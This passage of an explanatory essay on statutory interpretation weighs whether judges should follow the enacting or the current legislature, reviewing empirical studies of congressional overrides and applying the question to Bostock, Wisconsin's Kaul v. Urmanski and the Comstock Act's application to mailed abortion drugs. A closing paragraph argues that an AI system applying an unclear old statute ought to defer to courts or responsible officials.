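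Periods when the Court's own ideal lies inside the interval are more informative, because justices who only want to avoid an override then have no reason to depart from it. It also helps to look at periods when new justices arrive and Congress stays the same, because the new justices should make no difference if judges follow either legislature faithfully. To test Elhauge's rule, a researcher would also have to separate unclear statutes from clear ones and record what official action existed when the Court decided each case.

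### Labor cases from 1949 to 1988

The evidence Elhauge discusses includes *Congressional Control or Judicial Independence* (Spiller and Gely, 1992), a study of Supreme Court decisions on labor relations. The subject suits this kind of research because most decisions favor either unions or employers. According to an earlier draft (1990), Spiller and Gely collected 171 decisions interpreting the National Labor Relations Act, the main federal law on unions, and calculated the percentage of each year's decisions that favored the union.

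The researchers measured what Congress wanted using ratings from Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal group that scores members of Congress on their votes. They used the scores of the two committee chairs in charge of labor law, one in each chamber, and assumed that no bill could pass without both chairs' support. The gridlock interval therefore runs from one chair's position to the other's, and when the Court is outside it, the nearer chair's position limits the Court's decisions. The researchers couldn't observe the Court's own position, so they estimated it from factors such as the share of Democrats among the justices, looking for the combination that best fitted the decisions.

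In the published version, Congress constrained the Court in at least half of the period. A ten-point rise in the ADA score of the member of Congress who set the limit, or in the Court's estimated score, raised the chance of a pro-union decision by about eight percentage points. The model predicted decisions better than both a model in which justices ignored Congress and one in which they simply applied the law.

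These estimates are based on little data. The draft's sample has a little over four decisions a year, so in a typical year one case could change the percentage by more than twenty points. The model also leaves out the president and gives the committee chairs complete control over legislation. In the draft, when the Court was more pro-union than both chairs, a higher score for the chair who set the limit was not associated with more pro-union decisions. Spiller and Gely acknowledge that this may mean they specified the model wrongly.

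Even if the estimates are right, parts of the study fit Elhauge's rule poorly. In the model, the justices follow their own politics when the Court's position lies between those of the two chairs, but Elhauge would have them follow the last coalition that could legislate. Spiller and Gely also found no sign that the Court deferred to the National Labor Relations Board, which administers the Act, although agency rulings are Elhauge's main example of official action. He could reply that the Board's rulings are weaker evidence of what current politicians want because its members serve fixed terms.

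The enacting and current legislatures are also harder to distinguish in the early years. Congress rewrote the Act in 1947, over President Truman's veto, and amended it again in 1959. A justice in 1950 who followed only the enactors of the 1947 amendments was following a coalition just three years old.

### How often does Congress constrain the Court?

If political scientists infer a justice's politics from her votes in statutory cases, any deference to Congress in those votes becomes part of the measure of her politics. Segal (1997), in *Separation-of-Powers Games in the Positive Theory of Congress and Courts*, avoided this circularity by inferring the justices' politics from constitutional cases on civil liberties, in which Congress can't reverse the Court with an ordinary statute. He compared a model in which justices vote for the policies they prefer with one in which they adjust their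 votes to avoid a reversal, and concluded that they overwhelmingly vote for what they prefer.

In *Dynamic Agenda-Setting on the United States Supreme Court* (2002), Epstein, Segal and Victor examined an earlier stage of the Court's work, the choice of which cases to hear. The Court was then receiving more than 7,000 petitions a year and agreeing to hear about 1 percent of them. A majority that feared an override could turn down cases about statutes and take constitutional cases instead. They tested whether this happened in the terms from 1946 to 1992. The share of statutory cases ranged from 40.5 percent in the 1976 term to 77.6 percent in the 1956 term.

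One study estimated which Supreme Court decisions Congress and the president could have reversed each year under two accounts of how Congress works. In one, committees control which bills reach the floor, and in the other, the majority party does. Congress and the president could have reversed the middle justice's position in only four terms under the committee account and three under the party account. By itself, the distance between the Court and Congress had no clear effect on the kinds of cases the Court took.

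Congress is less likely to challenge a decision when the justices agree. Among decisions from 1978 to 1984, it scrutinized 28 percent of the unanimous ones and 48 percent of those decided five to four. Epstein and colleagues therefore expected a Court to avoid statutory cases when it was both divided and out of line with Congress, and their results supported this. On the party account, this combination lowered the share of statutory cases by about twelve percentage points in the 1947 term and nine in the 1976 term, but these estimates depend on a handful of years. Disagreement among the justices had a more consistent effect. Even when Congress posed no threat, the model predicts that 68 percent of cases will be statutory for the most united Courts and 53 percent for the most divided.

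Congress constrained the Court at least half the time in the labor study but in only three or four terms in this one. Much of the difference probably comes from how wide a gridlock interval the researchers used. Two committee chairs who share a party may want much the same thing, which leaves the Court little room between them. Adding the full chambers and the president's veto to the model makes more decisions safe from override. Suppose the chairs' preferences on a policy scale are 45 and 60, but the whole interval runs from 30 to 75. A Court that prefers 35 must give way in the first model but can rule as it prefers in the second.

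The docket study's findings are also consistent with both strategic judging and Elhauge's rule. A justice could turn away a statutory case because she wants to avoid an override, or because she believes the law obliges her to follow the current Congress and dislikes the result she would have to reach.

### When Congress strikes back

Strategic judging makes sense only if Congress overrides decisions it dislikes. Uribe, Spriggs and Hansford (2014), in *The Influence of Congressional Preferences on Legislative Overrides of Supreme Court Decisions*, note that earlier research had assumed this without testing it. Using overrides from 1946 to 1990, they found that Congress was more likely to override a decision the further the decision was from the views of the legislators whose support a bill needed. Congress was no less likely to act when the current Court seemed ready to strike down the new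 law. Its preferences also influenced how it responded to constitutional decisions, although most studies had assumed that it overrode only statutory ones.

The finding gives a strategic justice reason to fear that Congress will replace a decision, but it also shows that the Court didn't avoid every decision Congress would want to replace. Justices who voted for their own views, or who followed the legislature that enacted an old statute, would sometimes make such decisions.

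Congress can also punish a court without overriding it. In a study of constitutional cases, Segal, Westerland and Lindquist found that the justices did not seem to consider the chance of an override but struck down fewer laws when they were ideologically distant from Congress. They may have been protecting the Court itself. Elhauge mentions several ways Congress can retaliate, including hearings, smaller budgets, limits on jurisdiction and the refusal of pay raises. A Court worried about these might move toward Congress even when its preferred reading lay safely inside the gridlock interval. So even if a Court whose ideal was 60 became stricter after the election, that wouldn't prove it was following Elhauge's rule.

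### Does the evidence favor Elhauge?

Elhauge argued in 2002 that the statistics fit his theory at least as well as they fit strategic judging. He also discussed evidence that about 70 percent of the justices' private conference discussions refer to what Congress or other parts of the government want or might do. This evidence is hard to interpret on its own, since a justice could mention Congress's wishes because she felt bound by them or because she wanted to get around them.

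Elhauge's better argument is that strategic judging often wouldn't bring the law closer to what the Court wants. Suppose the Court's ideal is 10, and Congress would replace any reading below 40 with 55. If the chance of an override is 8 percent, the top of his range, a reading of 10 leaves the law an average of 3.6 points from the Court's ideal, while a reading of 40 leaves it 30 points away for certain. The Court should give way only if an override is more than two-thirds likely. That is a very high threshold, even if the chance is well above average for a decision this far from Congress, as Uribe and colleagues give reason to think. Elhauge adds that self-interested justices would enjoy their preferred result until Congress acted, and could then interpret the override to suit themselves.

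He also points out that Congress would never override justices who knew exactly what it would accept and wanted to avoid a reversal. Congress does override real courts, and Elhauge offers several explanations. Courts may be applying a clear statute that the current Congress dislikes, or following the enactors because they lack evidence of current preferences. They may also have misjudged what could pass, or be trying to provoke Congress into responding. All of these are possible, but Congress would also override justices who simply voted their own views.

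Elhauge rejects that simpler explanation partly because the research available to him had found that overrides did not become more common as the Court and Congress moved apart politically. Uribe and colleagues later found that they did, at least when distance was measured between a decision and the legislators who mattered. This removes one of his reasons for preferring his own account. Later counts do support his claim that most overrides are neither partisan nor controversial.

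As further evidence, he notes that courts sometimes ask Congress to override them. A majority that does this is not trying to avoid an override. It may think a clear text or the enactors' purpose requires a result it regrets. That would fit his theory, but it would also fit ordinary loyalty to the enacting legislature. A request from a dissenter is much weaker evidence, because she lost and would like Congress to reverse the result.

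The evidence therefore counts heavily against the idea that justices foresee Congress's response perfectly and always avoid an override. It gives much less support to Elhauge's claim that they follow current preferences as a default rule. If that claim is right, they should read unclear statutes differently after a new agency ruling or a related statute, but read clear ones much as before. A yearly percentage of pro-union decisions combines both kinds of statute. *Rutherford* and *Bob Jones* fit the pattern he predicts, but a few well-chosen cases can't show how common it is.

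### Counting overrides

Until the 1990s, many scholars assumed that Congress rarely responded to the Supreme Court's readings of statutes. Eskridge's 1991 study changed that view by identifying 121 decisions that Congress had overridden between 1967 and 1990. Frost's *Academic highlight*, a 2014 account of the later dispute, puts Eskridge's average at twelve overrides per two-year Congress from 1975 to 1990. The legal scholar Richard Hasen updated the study in 2013 and found an average of only 2.8 per Congress from 2001 to 2012. He dated the decline to about 1991.

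By contrast, Christiansen and Eskridge (2014), in *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011*, counted 275 decisions that Congress overrode over the whole period. Overrides peaked in the 1990s and fell sharply only after 1998. Frost reports that the four Congresses from 1991 to 1999 overrode eighty-six decisions, an average of more than twenty each.

Hasen began with the same broad definition of an override as Christiansen and Eskridge. A statute is an override if it rejects a decision outright, would have changed the result of the case, or leaves that result alone but would change the results of later cases. But Hasen counted an override only if a congressional committee's report mentioned the Court's decision, because he wanted cases in which Congress had knowingly replaced the Court's reading. Christiansen and Eskridge also searched other sources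 and included statutes that changed the law without mentioning the decision.

Suppose a court lets the mill keep its pond, and ten years later Congress passes a long water bill that defines "discharge" to include seepage. The committee's report never mentions the mill. Christiansen and Eskridge would count this as an override, but Hasen would not.

Nourse (2014) explains in *Overrides* that bills increasingly bypass committees, so a count of overrides based on committee reports will miss some. The Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, for example, replaced several Supreme Court decisions on prisoners' challenges to their convictions, but no definitive committee report listed them. *The Conscious Congress*, a reply by Christiansen, Eskridge and Thypin-Bermeo to Hasen and his co-author James Buatti, says that the Act's drafters nevertheless showed close knowledge of the Court's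 language. It adds that a sponsor may not mention a decision, to avoid attracting attention to her bill.

The broad count is better for measuring how long the Court's readings last, because a new statute can displace a reading even if no one in Congress had heard of the case. Hasen's narrower count is more useful to a judge who wants to know whether Congress has been noticing and correcting the Court's mistakes, since she can't infer much from the silence of legislators who didn't know about a decision.

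Christiansen and Eskridge distinguish *restorative* overrides, such as the Civil Rights Act of 1991, in which Congress says the Court abandoned an earlier legislative commitment, from *updating* overrides, in which Congress revises policy for new conditions without claiming that the Court made a mistake. Updating overrides are much more common in the broad count, usually have support from both parties, and often come decades after the decision. A court could predict the Congress of its own day perfectly and still have its decision overridden thirty years later, so the number of updating overrides is weak evidence of whether courts follow the current legislature when they decide.

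The study does lend some support to Elhauge's use of agencies as a guide to Congress. A federal agency was noticeably involved in 70 percent of the overrides, and its view prevailed in three-quarters of those. Congress was also more likely to override a decision that had rejected an agency's reading. But as Garrett's criticism suggests, part of this success may come from the president's veto rather than from agreement in Congress.

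### Why did overrides decline?

Hasen attributes the decline in overrides to growing hostility between the parties. Christiansen and colleagues accept that this played some part, especially after 2010, but they attribute much of the decline to a change in Congress's agenda. Congress turned from statutes that courts interpret constantly, such as those on civil rights and bankruptcy, to subjects in which courts matter less, such as national security and the reform of benefit programs. They note that the three Congresses between Hasen's starting date for the decline and theirs passed more overrides than any others in their study, when the parties were already far apart.

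Nourse's account is consistent with both explanations. A decision must first reach the congressional agenda, and a bill to change it must then win enough support from both parties to pass the Senate. She cautions that lower court decisions are much less visible than Supreme Court decisions. If researchers counted every federal court's readings of statutes, the share that Congress overrides would probably be far smaller.

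Neither count goes beyond 2012, but Christiansen and Eskridge thought a failure to override *Vance v. Ball State University* (2013) within the decade would suggest that the decline in overrides was lasting. In that case, the Court narrowed protection against harassment at work by a five-to-four vote, and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's dissent asked Congress to respond. Congress did not override the decision in that time. It has not stopped responding to the Court altogether. The Pregnant Workers Fairness Act of 2022 gave pregnant employees more protection than the Court had found in an older law in 2015, but one such statute can't show whether the overall rate of overrides has recovered.

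### What follows from fewer overrides

The most direct consequence is that courts' readings last longer, which makes it riskier to choose a reading in the hope that Congress will correct it. In the earlier example, a judge was 65 percent confident that Congress would spare the mill's pond but closed it anyway, because a mistaken closure had only a 20 percent chance of lasting. Suppose that chance rises to 60 percent, while the chance that a mistaken decision to spare the pond will last rises from 80 to 95 percent. Closing the pond now has a 39 percent chance of leaving a lasting mistake (0.65 × 0.60), and sparing it has a 33 percent chance (0.35 × 0.95), so the judge should go back to her best estimate and spare it.

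Congress's silence is also weaker evidence of approval when Congress rarely overrides readings it dislikes. Suppose a judge has no idea whether Congress approves of a reading, so she puts the chance at 50 percent. If Congress would override half of the readings it dislikes and none that it approves, its silence should raise her estimate to 67 percent (0.50 / 0.75). If it would override only a tenth of those it dislikes, the estimate should rise only to about 53 percent (0.50 / 0.95). Arguments like the one in *North Haven*, where the Court relied partly on Congress's failure to reject a rule, therefore need better evidence that Congress was able to act on the issue as well as aware of it.

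In 2015, Christiansen and colleagues expected the executive branch to gain at least as much power as the courts, because agencies could reinterpret statutes to soften the effect of old decisions. But since *Loper Bright*, more of the power Congress has left unused is likely to stay with judges.

The decline could also help separate the rival theories. If justices paid attention to Congress mainly because they feared overrides, their decisions should have followed its preferences less closely after 1998. If they instead believed the law required them to follow current preferences, they should have kept doing so wherever official action revealed those preferences. The labor study ends in 1988 and the docket study in 1992, so neither can show which happened.

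## How do the theories decide disputes over old statutes?

In three recent disputes over old American statutes, judges and officials argued less about which legislature to follow than about whether the words were clear or whether an intervening legislature had already changed the law. The statutes were a 1964 ban on sex discrimination at work, a nineteenth-century abortion ban in Wisconsin, and an 1873 law against mailing items used for abortion. In all three disputes, the enactors' wishes are fairly easy to guess, but the legislature sitting at the time of the decision was too divided to offer much guidance.

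### Gay and transgender employees

In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court decided three lawsuits together. Clayton County fired Gerald Bostock, who worked in child welfare, shortly after he joined a gay softball league. Altitude Express, a skydiving company, fired Donald Zarda days after he mentioned being gay. A funeral home hired Aimee Stephens when she presented as a man, and fired her when she said she planned to live and work as a woman. All three sued under Title VII, the law at issue in *Weber*, which forbids employers to discriminate against an individual because of sex. The Court ruled for the employees, six to three.

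Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, assumed for the sake of argument that "sex" in 1964 meant only whether a person was biologically male or female. He imagined a man and a woman who are both attracted to men and are otherwise alike in every way that matters to their employer. If the employer fires the man for this attraction but keeps the woman, his sex is one cause of the firing, because the employer accepts the same trait in a woman. The same reasoning covers an employee like Stephens. An employer who fires gay men and lesbians alike still breaks the law, because Title VII protects individuals rather than men or women as groups.

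According to OnLabor's *Opinion Summary*, Justice Samuel Alito objected that the two employees in the comparison differ in sexual orientation as well as in sex, so the example doesn't show that sex was the reason. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued that most people would say Bostock and Zarda lost their jobs "because they were gay, not because they were men." He thought Gorsuch had combined the literal meanings of separate words and missed what the whole phrase meant to an ordinary reader.

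All nine justices claimed to be following the words as people understood them in 1964. They disagreed about how much it mattered that hardly anyone in 1964 would have expected this result. Alito emphasized that psychiatrists then classified homosexuality as a disorder and that nearly every state treated gay sex as a crime. Gorsuch conceded that those who passed the Act might not have anticipated the outcome, but replied that they had chosen broad words, which courts had already applied in ways few people expected. In 1998, for example, the Court had held that Title VII protects men from sexual harassment by other men at work.

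Gorsuch's comparison could have been explained to the Congress of 1964, but most members would probably have amended the bill to exclude gay employees rather than accept the point. By the test suggested earlier for separating changes of fact from changes of preference, this disagreement is political. A judge using Posner's imaginative reconstruction would therefore rule for the employers, while a textualist could rule for either side.

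Eskridge, Brian Slocum and the linguist Stefan Gries discuss the decision in *The Meaning of Sex* (2021). They argue that an old statute's coverage can change in two ways. A word may acquire a new meaning, as "organic waste" did in the Lakes Act example, or society may change so that the same meaning covers cases nobody had thought of. Harassment is an example of the second. Women faced it at work in 1964, but few people then saw it as discrimination. Courts later held that Title VII covered it, although "discriminate" and "sex" had not acquired new meanings.

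This helps explain how *Bostock* could follow the words of 1964 and still surprise the people who wrote them. But gay employees, unlike the laptops that English law now counts as stolen goods, already existed in 1964. The main change was in how other people regarded them. The judge still has to decide whether the new attitude helped her see what the words had always covered or led her to read them more broadly.

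### What Congress could have passed in 2020

If Gorsuch was right that the text was clear, Elhauge's judge would stop at the first step and rule for the employees, whatever either Congress wanted. Kavanaugh gave a reason to doubt that it was clear. In the first ten federal appeals courts to consider whether Title VII covered sexual orientation, all thirty judges had said no. Those judges may have been wrong, perhaps because they considered what Congress expected rather than what it wrote. Still, their rulings would have given some support to a judge who found the text unclear, and she would then have looked for the current legislature's preferences.

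According to Kavanaugh's dissent, the House voted 235 to 184 in 2007 to ban job discrimination based on sexual orientation, the Senate passed a similar bill 64 to 32 in 2013, and the House passed the broader Equality Act 236 to 173 in 2019. Bloomberg Government's *LGBT Workers Shielded From On-Job Bias, U.S. Supreme Court Says* reports that the Equality Act had stalled in the Senate when the Court ruled. So each chamber had supported protection, but the two had never agreed on a bill in the same Congress. The Trump administration also opposed the 2019 bill.

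Federal agencies offered no clearer guide, because they disagreed. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had concluded by 2015 that Title VII covered gay and transgender employees, and it had brought the original lawsuit on Stephens's behalf. But by the time her case reached the Supreme Court, the Justice Department was arguing for the employers. A judge who treated agency action as evidence of what Congress would enact would have had to choose between the two agencies.

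A compromise might have been easier to pass than the Equality Act. One bill before the House would have protected gay and transgender people, with exemptions for religious organizations. But the Court could hardly write those exemptions itself, and it left most questions about religious employers to later cases. The judge may therefore have had no available reading that matched the policy Congress could have passed.

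So if the text was unclear, Elhauge's rule probably favored the employers. With no reliable evidence of what the Congress of 2020 would enact, the judge would fall back on the preference of the Congress of 1964, which is fairly clear. The rule would then have given the older answer, even though it is designed to keep old statutes current. The newer answer came from a textualist opinion.

A judge following Eskridge would have found the case easier. The text at least permitted the employees' reading. Earlier decisions had extended Title VII to harassment and to penalties for not conforming to sex stereotypes, and by 2020 the Court had recognized a right to same-sex marriage. On his approach, these developments favor the employees even though the Senate had not acted. Kavanaugh thought the Court should have waited because the Senate had not acted, since amending Title VII was Congress's job.

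The majority refused to infer anything from later Congresses' failure to amend Title VII, treating it as irrelevant to what an earlier Congress had enacted. Gorsuch suggested that some members might have thought the law already covered gay employees, while others might have hoped nobody would notice that it did, or might not have considered the question. The majority's position is more consistent than the one the Court took in *Bob Jones*, where it relied on failed bills, but it excludes evidence that may sometimes be informative.

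### A ban that later laws may have replaced

The main issue in the Wisconsin Supreme Court case *Kaul v. Urmanski* (2025) was whether a statute was still in force. The statute, which dates from 1849, makes it a felony for anyone other than the mother to intentionally destroy the life of an unborn child, except for abortions needed to save her life. The state couldn't enforce it against most abortions after *Roe v. Wade* (1973) recognized a constitutional right to abortion. When the US Supreme Court overruled *Roe* in *Dobbs* (2022), it was unclear whether the ban applied again. Josh Kaul, the state's attorney general, sued the district attorneys who might enforce it, including Joel Urmanski of Sheboygan County.

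Courthouse News reports that the trial court ruled that the statute's words about destroying the life of an unborn child do not prohibit consensual medical abortion. The judge relied on *State v. Black*, a 1994 decision in which the state supreme court read a neighboring provision to cover attacks that kill an unborn child, not abortions that women choose. On appeal, the supreme court instead held, by four votes to three, that the legislature had already repealed the ban without saying so.

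A later statute can repeal an earlier one without mentioning it, which courts call *implied repeal*. This happens if the two conflict so badly that both can't operate, or if the later statute covers the whole subject and the legislature meant it as a replacement. Courts are reluctant to find an implied repeal because a legislature that wants to end a law can say so.

The Wisconsin majority relied on the second kind of implied repeal. Religion Clause's *Wisconsin Supreme Court* (2025) reproduces a passage in which Justice Rebecca Dallet wrote that fifty years of legislation had regulated the "who, what, where, when, and how" of abortion. In 1985 Wisconsin made abortion after viability a felony unless it was necessary for the woman's life or health, and in 2015 it banned most abortions after twenty weeks. Other laws governed what doctors must explain to patients, how long patients must wait,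 and when public money could pay. It would be strange for a state to regulate abortions in such detail while making almost all of them felonies. The conflict is clearest for an abortion after viability to protect a woman's health, which the 1985 ban exempts but the older law does not.

The three dissenters thought the court had itself repealed the old ban, and a good deal of evidence supports them. Urmanski argued that the legislature had declined to repeal the ban when it passed the 1985 law. In 2012 the legislature deleted the parts of the old statute that punished the woman herself and left the rest in place, which suggests that it thought the statute was still in effect. The informed-consent law also provides that nothing in it makes an otherwise unlawful abortion lawful.

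*Roe* further weakens the majority's inference. From 1973 to 2022 the legislature could not have enforced a general ban, so its only practical choice was between regulating abortion and leaving it unregulated. A legislator who voted for a twenty-week limit in 2015 may have wanted a complete ban and settled for what the courts would allow. Her vote is poor evidence that she meant to replace the older law. Dallet's reading is still possible, since a legislature can replace a law it considers defunct. But the detail of the later statutes can't show this by itself, because a legislature waiting for *Roe* to be overruled might have passed the same ones.

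### How implied repeal differs from following current preferences

Implied repeal and the current-preferences rule both let newer politics displace older law, but a court that finds an implied repeal is applying a later statute that a legislature enacted. It asks what that statute did when it passed, not what legislators now in office would do.

The two can diverge. Suppose Congress passed a Ponds Act in 2010 that set permits, inspections and lining standards for every industrial pond beside a lake. A court might conclude that the Ponds Act had replaced the Lakes Act for those ponds, even if the words of the Lakes Act plainly covered seepage and today's Congress would like to close every pond. Under Elhauge's rule, a judge could not override the clear words of the Lakes Act, but if those words were unclear, the judge would follow what today's Congress would enact.

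Attorney General Kaul's *Response Brief* (2024) made a similar distinction. It argued that the legislature had accepted *State v. Black* by leaving the old statute alone and legislating on related subjects after 1994, and separately that the later laws had repealed the ban by implication. The first argument relies partly on the legislature's silence, so it has the weaknesses of every argument from inaction. The second relies on statutes that both chambers passed and a governor signed.

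In 2025 the sitting legislature probably could not have enacted anything on the main question, because Republicans controlled both chambers and Governor Tony Evers, a Democrat, wanted to repeal the ban and could veto any new one. If the ban was still in force and its meaning was clear, Elhauge's judge would have applied it. If she thought the old and new laws together were unclear, she would have looked for the last coalition that could legislate, probably the one that passed the twenty-week limit. She would then have had to guess what that coalition would have enacted without *Roe*, and it might well have chosen something close to the old ban.

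Eskridge's judge could reach the majority's result more directly by treating the later statutes, decades of legal abortion and the changed position of women since 1849 as reasons not to revive the ban. So could a judge who followed Calabresi and discarded the ban as obsolete. The majority attributed the repeal to the legislature instead of claiming that power for itself, and the dissenters denied that the legislature had repealed the ban. Wisconsin's voters elect their justices, and abortion had been a central issue in the 2023 election that changed the court's majority, so the decision may have reflected current opinion in the state. That would make it more democratic in one sense, but it wouldn't show that the majority was right about the repeal.

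### Mail and the Comstock Act

The Comstock Act of 1873 bans mailing obscene material and every article "designed, adapted, or intended for producing abortion", and a companion provision applies to private carriers. Read literally, these provisions make it a felony to mail mifepristone, a drug used in most American abortions, even to a clinic in a state where abortion is legal.

A week after *Dobbs*, the Postal Service asked the Justice Department whether that was the law. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the executive branch, concluded in *Application of the Comstock Act to the Mailing of Prescription Drugs* (2022) that mailing the drugs is legal unless the sender intends the recipient to use them unlawfully. It added that knowing a package is going to a state with strict abortion laws doesn't prove such an intent. Every state allows some uses of the drugs,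 such as treating a miscarriage or ending a pregnancy that threatens the woman's life.

The office argued that federal courts had settled on a narrower reading between 1915 and 1944, and that later Congresses had accepted it. It did not argue that modern values should soften an old law. The most important passage comes from *Youngs Rubber* (1930), a trademark dispute about Trojan condoms. The court said that the Act, taken literally, would stop a doctor from receiving drugs for proper medical purposes. It thought Congress could not have meant this, and suggested that the Act applies only if the sender intends an illegal use. Another appeals court adopted that suggestion in 1933. In 1936 the *Youngs Rubber* court applied it to contraceptive devices that a New York gynecologist had imported from Japan.

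In that 1936 case, *United States v. One Package*, the court's reasoning was close to Posner's imaginative reconstruction. It held that the Act covered only articles Congress would have condemned "if it had understood all the conditions under which they were to be used". It also noted that one part of the original Act referred to "unlawful abortion" while others said only "abortion", and thought Congress was unlikely to have intended the difference. A textualist could draw the opposite conclusion from the same wording, since Congress could have written "unlawful" in the other parts too.

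These decisions support a medical exception more strongly than they support the office's other conclusions. The leading cases concerned contraception, as the office acknowledged, although *Youngs Rubber* also mentioned abortion. The court in the earliest case, from 1915, read the Act to exempt a doctor who would operate to save a woman's life. But it also said that the local definition of abortion was immaterial under the national law. On that view, a state's permitting elective abortion would not make it legal to mail drugs there for that purpose. The office assumed, without deciding, that state law was relevant.

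### Did later Congresses accept the narrow reading?

A 1945 House committee report on revising the federal criminal code included a note that drew Congress's attention to the appeals court decisions and quoted *Youngs Rubber* at length. Congress enacted the revised code in 1948 and kept the abortion provision's wording. It amended the Act again in 1955, 1958, 1971 and 1994 without rejecting the courts' reading. The office inferred, as the Court had in *North Haven*, that Congress had accepted a reading it knew about and did not change.

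The Post Office had also accepted the narrow reading. In 1951 its chief lawyer told a postmaster in Arizona that doctors could mail contraceptives to patients. In 1970 the Postmaster General told Congress that the courts and his department allowed such mailings when their purpose was lawful. Congress then removed most of the Act's restrictions on contraceptives but kept those on abortion. This shows that Congress knew about the narrow reading, but it is less clear that members approved of applying it to abortion, since the Postmaster General had described it only for contraceptives and Congress relaxed only those restrictions.

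The office's most recent legislative evidence was a 2007 law that continued the Food and Drug Administration's restrictions on mifepristone. Two senators who had opposed the drug's approval said in the debate that the law would apply to it, but nobody mentioned the Comstock Act. The office inferred that Congress did not think the Act banned all shipment of the drug. A simpler explanation is that *Roe* had made the Act's abortion provisions unenforceable, so nobody had much reason to mention them. As in Wisconsin, a constitutional decision had taken away one of the legislature's options, which made its choices harder to interpret.

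Critics of the office's reading start with the statute's text. The Heritage Foundation's *The Justice Department Is Wrong* argues that the provision unambiguously prohibits mailing abortion drugs, and that the office's reading would make it virtually unenforceable. *Anti-abortion groups urge attorney general to halt mailing of abortion pills* (Moseley-Morris, 2026) describes a similar complaint in a letter to Attorney General Todd Blanche from Advancing American Freedom, a conservative group. The group says that a sender's intent and a recipient's plans are unknowable, so a law that depends on them is a dead letter. That overstates the difficulty, because prosecutors prove intent in many kinds of cases. But the objection is fair in practice, since a company that ships thousands of packages will rarely know how each buyer means to use the drug.

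Some evidence also suggests that a later Congress understood the Act more broadly. In 1978 a House subcommittee proposed rewriting the provision to require prosecutors to prove that the sender intended an illegal abortion, and its report described this as a change in the law. One subcommittee doesn't represent all of Congress, and the proposal failed, but the report weakens the claim that everyone had accepted the narrow reading.

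If the words are clear and no later Congress changed their effect, all the theories that put clear text first would apply the ban, and only Eskridge's would leave much room to depart from it. If the words are unclear, a judge who follows the enactors must decide which enactors count. The Congress of 1873 would probably have wanted to stop drugs for elective abortions, though perhaps not drugs that a doctor needed to save a life. The Congress of 1948 had the court decisions available when it re-enacted the provision, so its understanding has at least as good a claim to govern the text now in force. The ratification argument therefore supports following a later enacting legislature, and a judge could accept it without considering what today's Congress wants.

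The Congress of 2022 gave little guidance. A bill to protect access to abortion had failed in the Senate that May, and a bill to revive the Comstock Act would have faced President Biden's veto. Elhauge might have counted the Justice Department's opinion as official action, but Garrett's criticism applies strongly. The opinion showed what the president's appointees preferred and what Congress was unlikely to override. If a new administration reversed the opinion, Congress's supposed preference would reverse too, even though no member had changed her vote.

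Because this is a criminal law, some judges would prefer the narrow reading under the rule of lenity. Elhauge justifies that rule on the ground that Congress will readily correct a mistake that favors the defendant. That explanation doesn't fit well here, because the drug's makers and its opponents are both organized, and each side can probably block the other's bill.

### Where the dispute stood in late 2026

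The Supreme Court had still not decided what the Act means. Louisiana, which bans most abortions, had challenged a 2023 change in federal rules that let patients receive mifepristone without seeing a doctor in person. A federal appeals court suspended the change on May 1, 2026. Two weeks later, in *Danco Laboratories, LLC v. Louisiana* (2026), the Supreme Court put the suspension on hold while the appeal continued. The justices gave no reasons, so their order neither accepts nor rejects the 2022 opinion.

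Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that shipping the drug for abortions is already a crime under the Comstock Act and that its makers could not claim the lost profits as a harm. Alito also dissented but did not rely on the Act. He argued that the companies had not shown they faced serious harm and that mail-order prescriptions were helping people evade Louisiana's law.

The pending cases may not settle the question either. Law360's *5th Circ. Appears Skeptical Of La. Abortion Pill Suit* reports that the appeals court judges questioned in September whether Louisiana was entitled to sue. Moseley-Morris's *Federal judge pauses mifepristone case until after elections* (2026) reports that a Texas judge put off a separate challenge to mifepristone's approval until December. ABC News' *FDA says its review of abortion pill will continue into next year* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug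 Administration expected its safety review to run into 2027.

Blanche had promised to evaluate the 2022 opinion, but the opinion was still on the department's website in mid-November. In *Democrats Will Get to Confirm New FDA Chief, Mail-Order Abortions May Continue*, an article on an anti-abortion news site, Ertelt (2026) expected Democrats in the next Senate to control the confirmation of a new FDA head. A Democratic Senate would make a stricter mailing law even less likely, but repealing the Comstock Act would still require President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

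People who mail the drug face the kind of uncertainty that D'Amato complained about. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so a later administration could try to prosecute shipments that the current opinion allows. The senders could answer that they relied on the government's advice, but they can't be sure that a court would accept that defense.

### When the choice of legislature matters

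The table applies the same questions to all three disputes. "Elhauge's rule" here means the result if a judge finds the law unclear.

| | *Bostock* | *Kaul* | Comstock Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main point in dispute | Whether the text clearly covers the employees | Whether later laws repealed the ban | Whether the text is clear, and whether later Congresses narrowed it |
| Original enactors' likely preference | No protection | A ban with a life-saving exception | No mailing for elective abortions |
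| What could pass at the time | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
| Elhauge's rule | Probably for the employers | Uncertain, perhaps for the ban | Depends on how much weight the 2022 opinion deserves |
| Eskridge's theory | For the employees | Probably against the ban | Probably for the narrow reading |
| Result | For the employees, 6–3 | Ban repealed, 4–3 | Narrow reading by the Justice Department, with no Supreme Court ruling |

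*Bostock* depended on whether the text was clear. Choosing between the Congress of 1964 and the Congress of 2020 would have made little difference, because the later one had no settled position and, under Elhauge's rule, the judge would then have followed the earlier one. The judges in *Kaul* did have to choose between legislatures, but between the one that passed the ban and those that regulated abortion from 1985 onward. The Comstock dispute involves both kinds of question, since anyone who doesn't find the text clear and unchanged must also decide how much authority the Congress of 1948 has over words first written in 1873.

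The sitting legislature was deadlocked in all three disputes, partly because of how such cases arise. If Congress had agreed about gay employees or abortion drugs, it could have passed a law, which might have left nothing for a court to decide. Famous cases on divisive subjects therefore show little of the current-preferences rule's effect. The rule is more likely to change the result when a statute is unclear and Congress has recently acted on a related subject but never returned to the disputed point. *Bob Jones* came closer to this, because the 1976 law on social clubs gave the judges a recent vote to consider. Most such disputes are probably about tax, benefits or pollution permits, and few people outside the agency and the industry will hear of them.

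## Which legislature should an AI system follow when it applies an old statute?

An AI system that finds an old statute unclear should usually not decide for itself whether to follow the legislature that enacted it or the current one. If the system decides claims for a government agency, it should apply the reading that courts or responsible officials have already adopted. If there is none, it should ask an official who has the authority to decide which legislature to follow. The main reason is that one system may apply the same reading to hundreds of thousands of people, and it has neither a court's authority nor an agency head's accountability to elected politicians.

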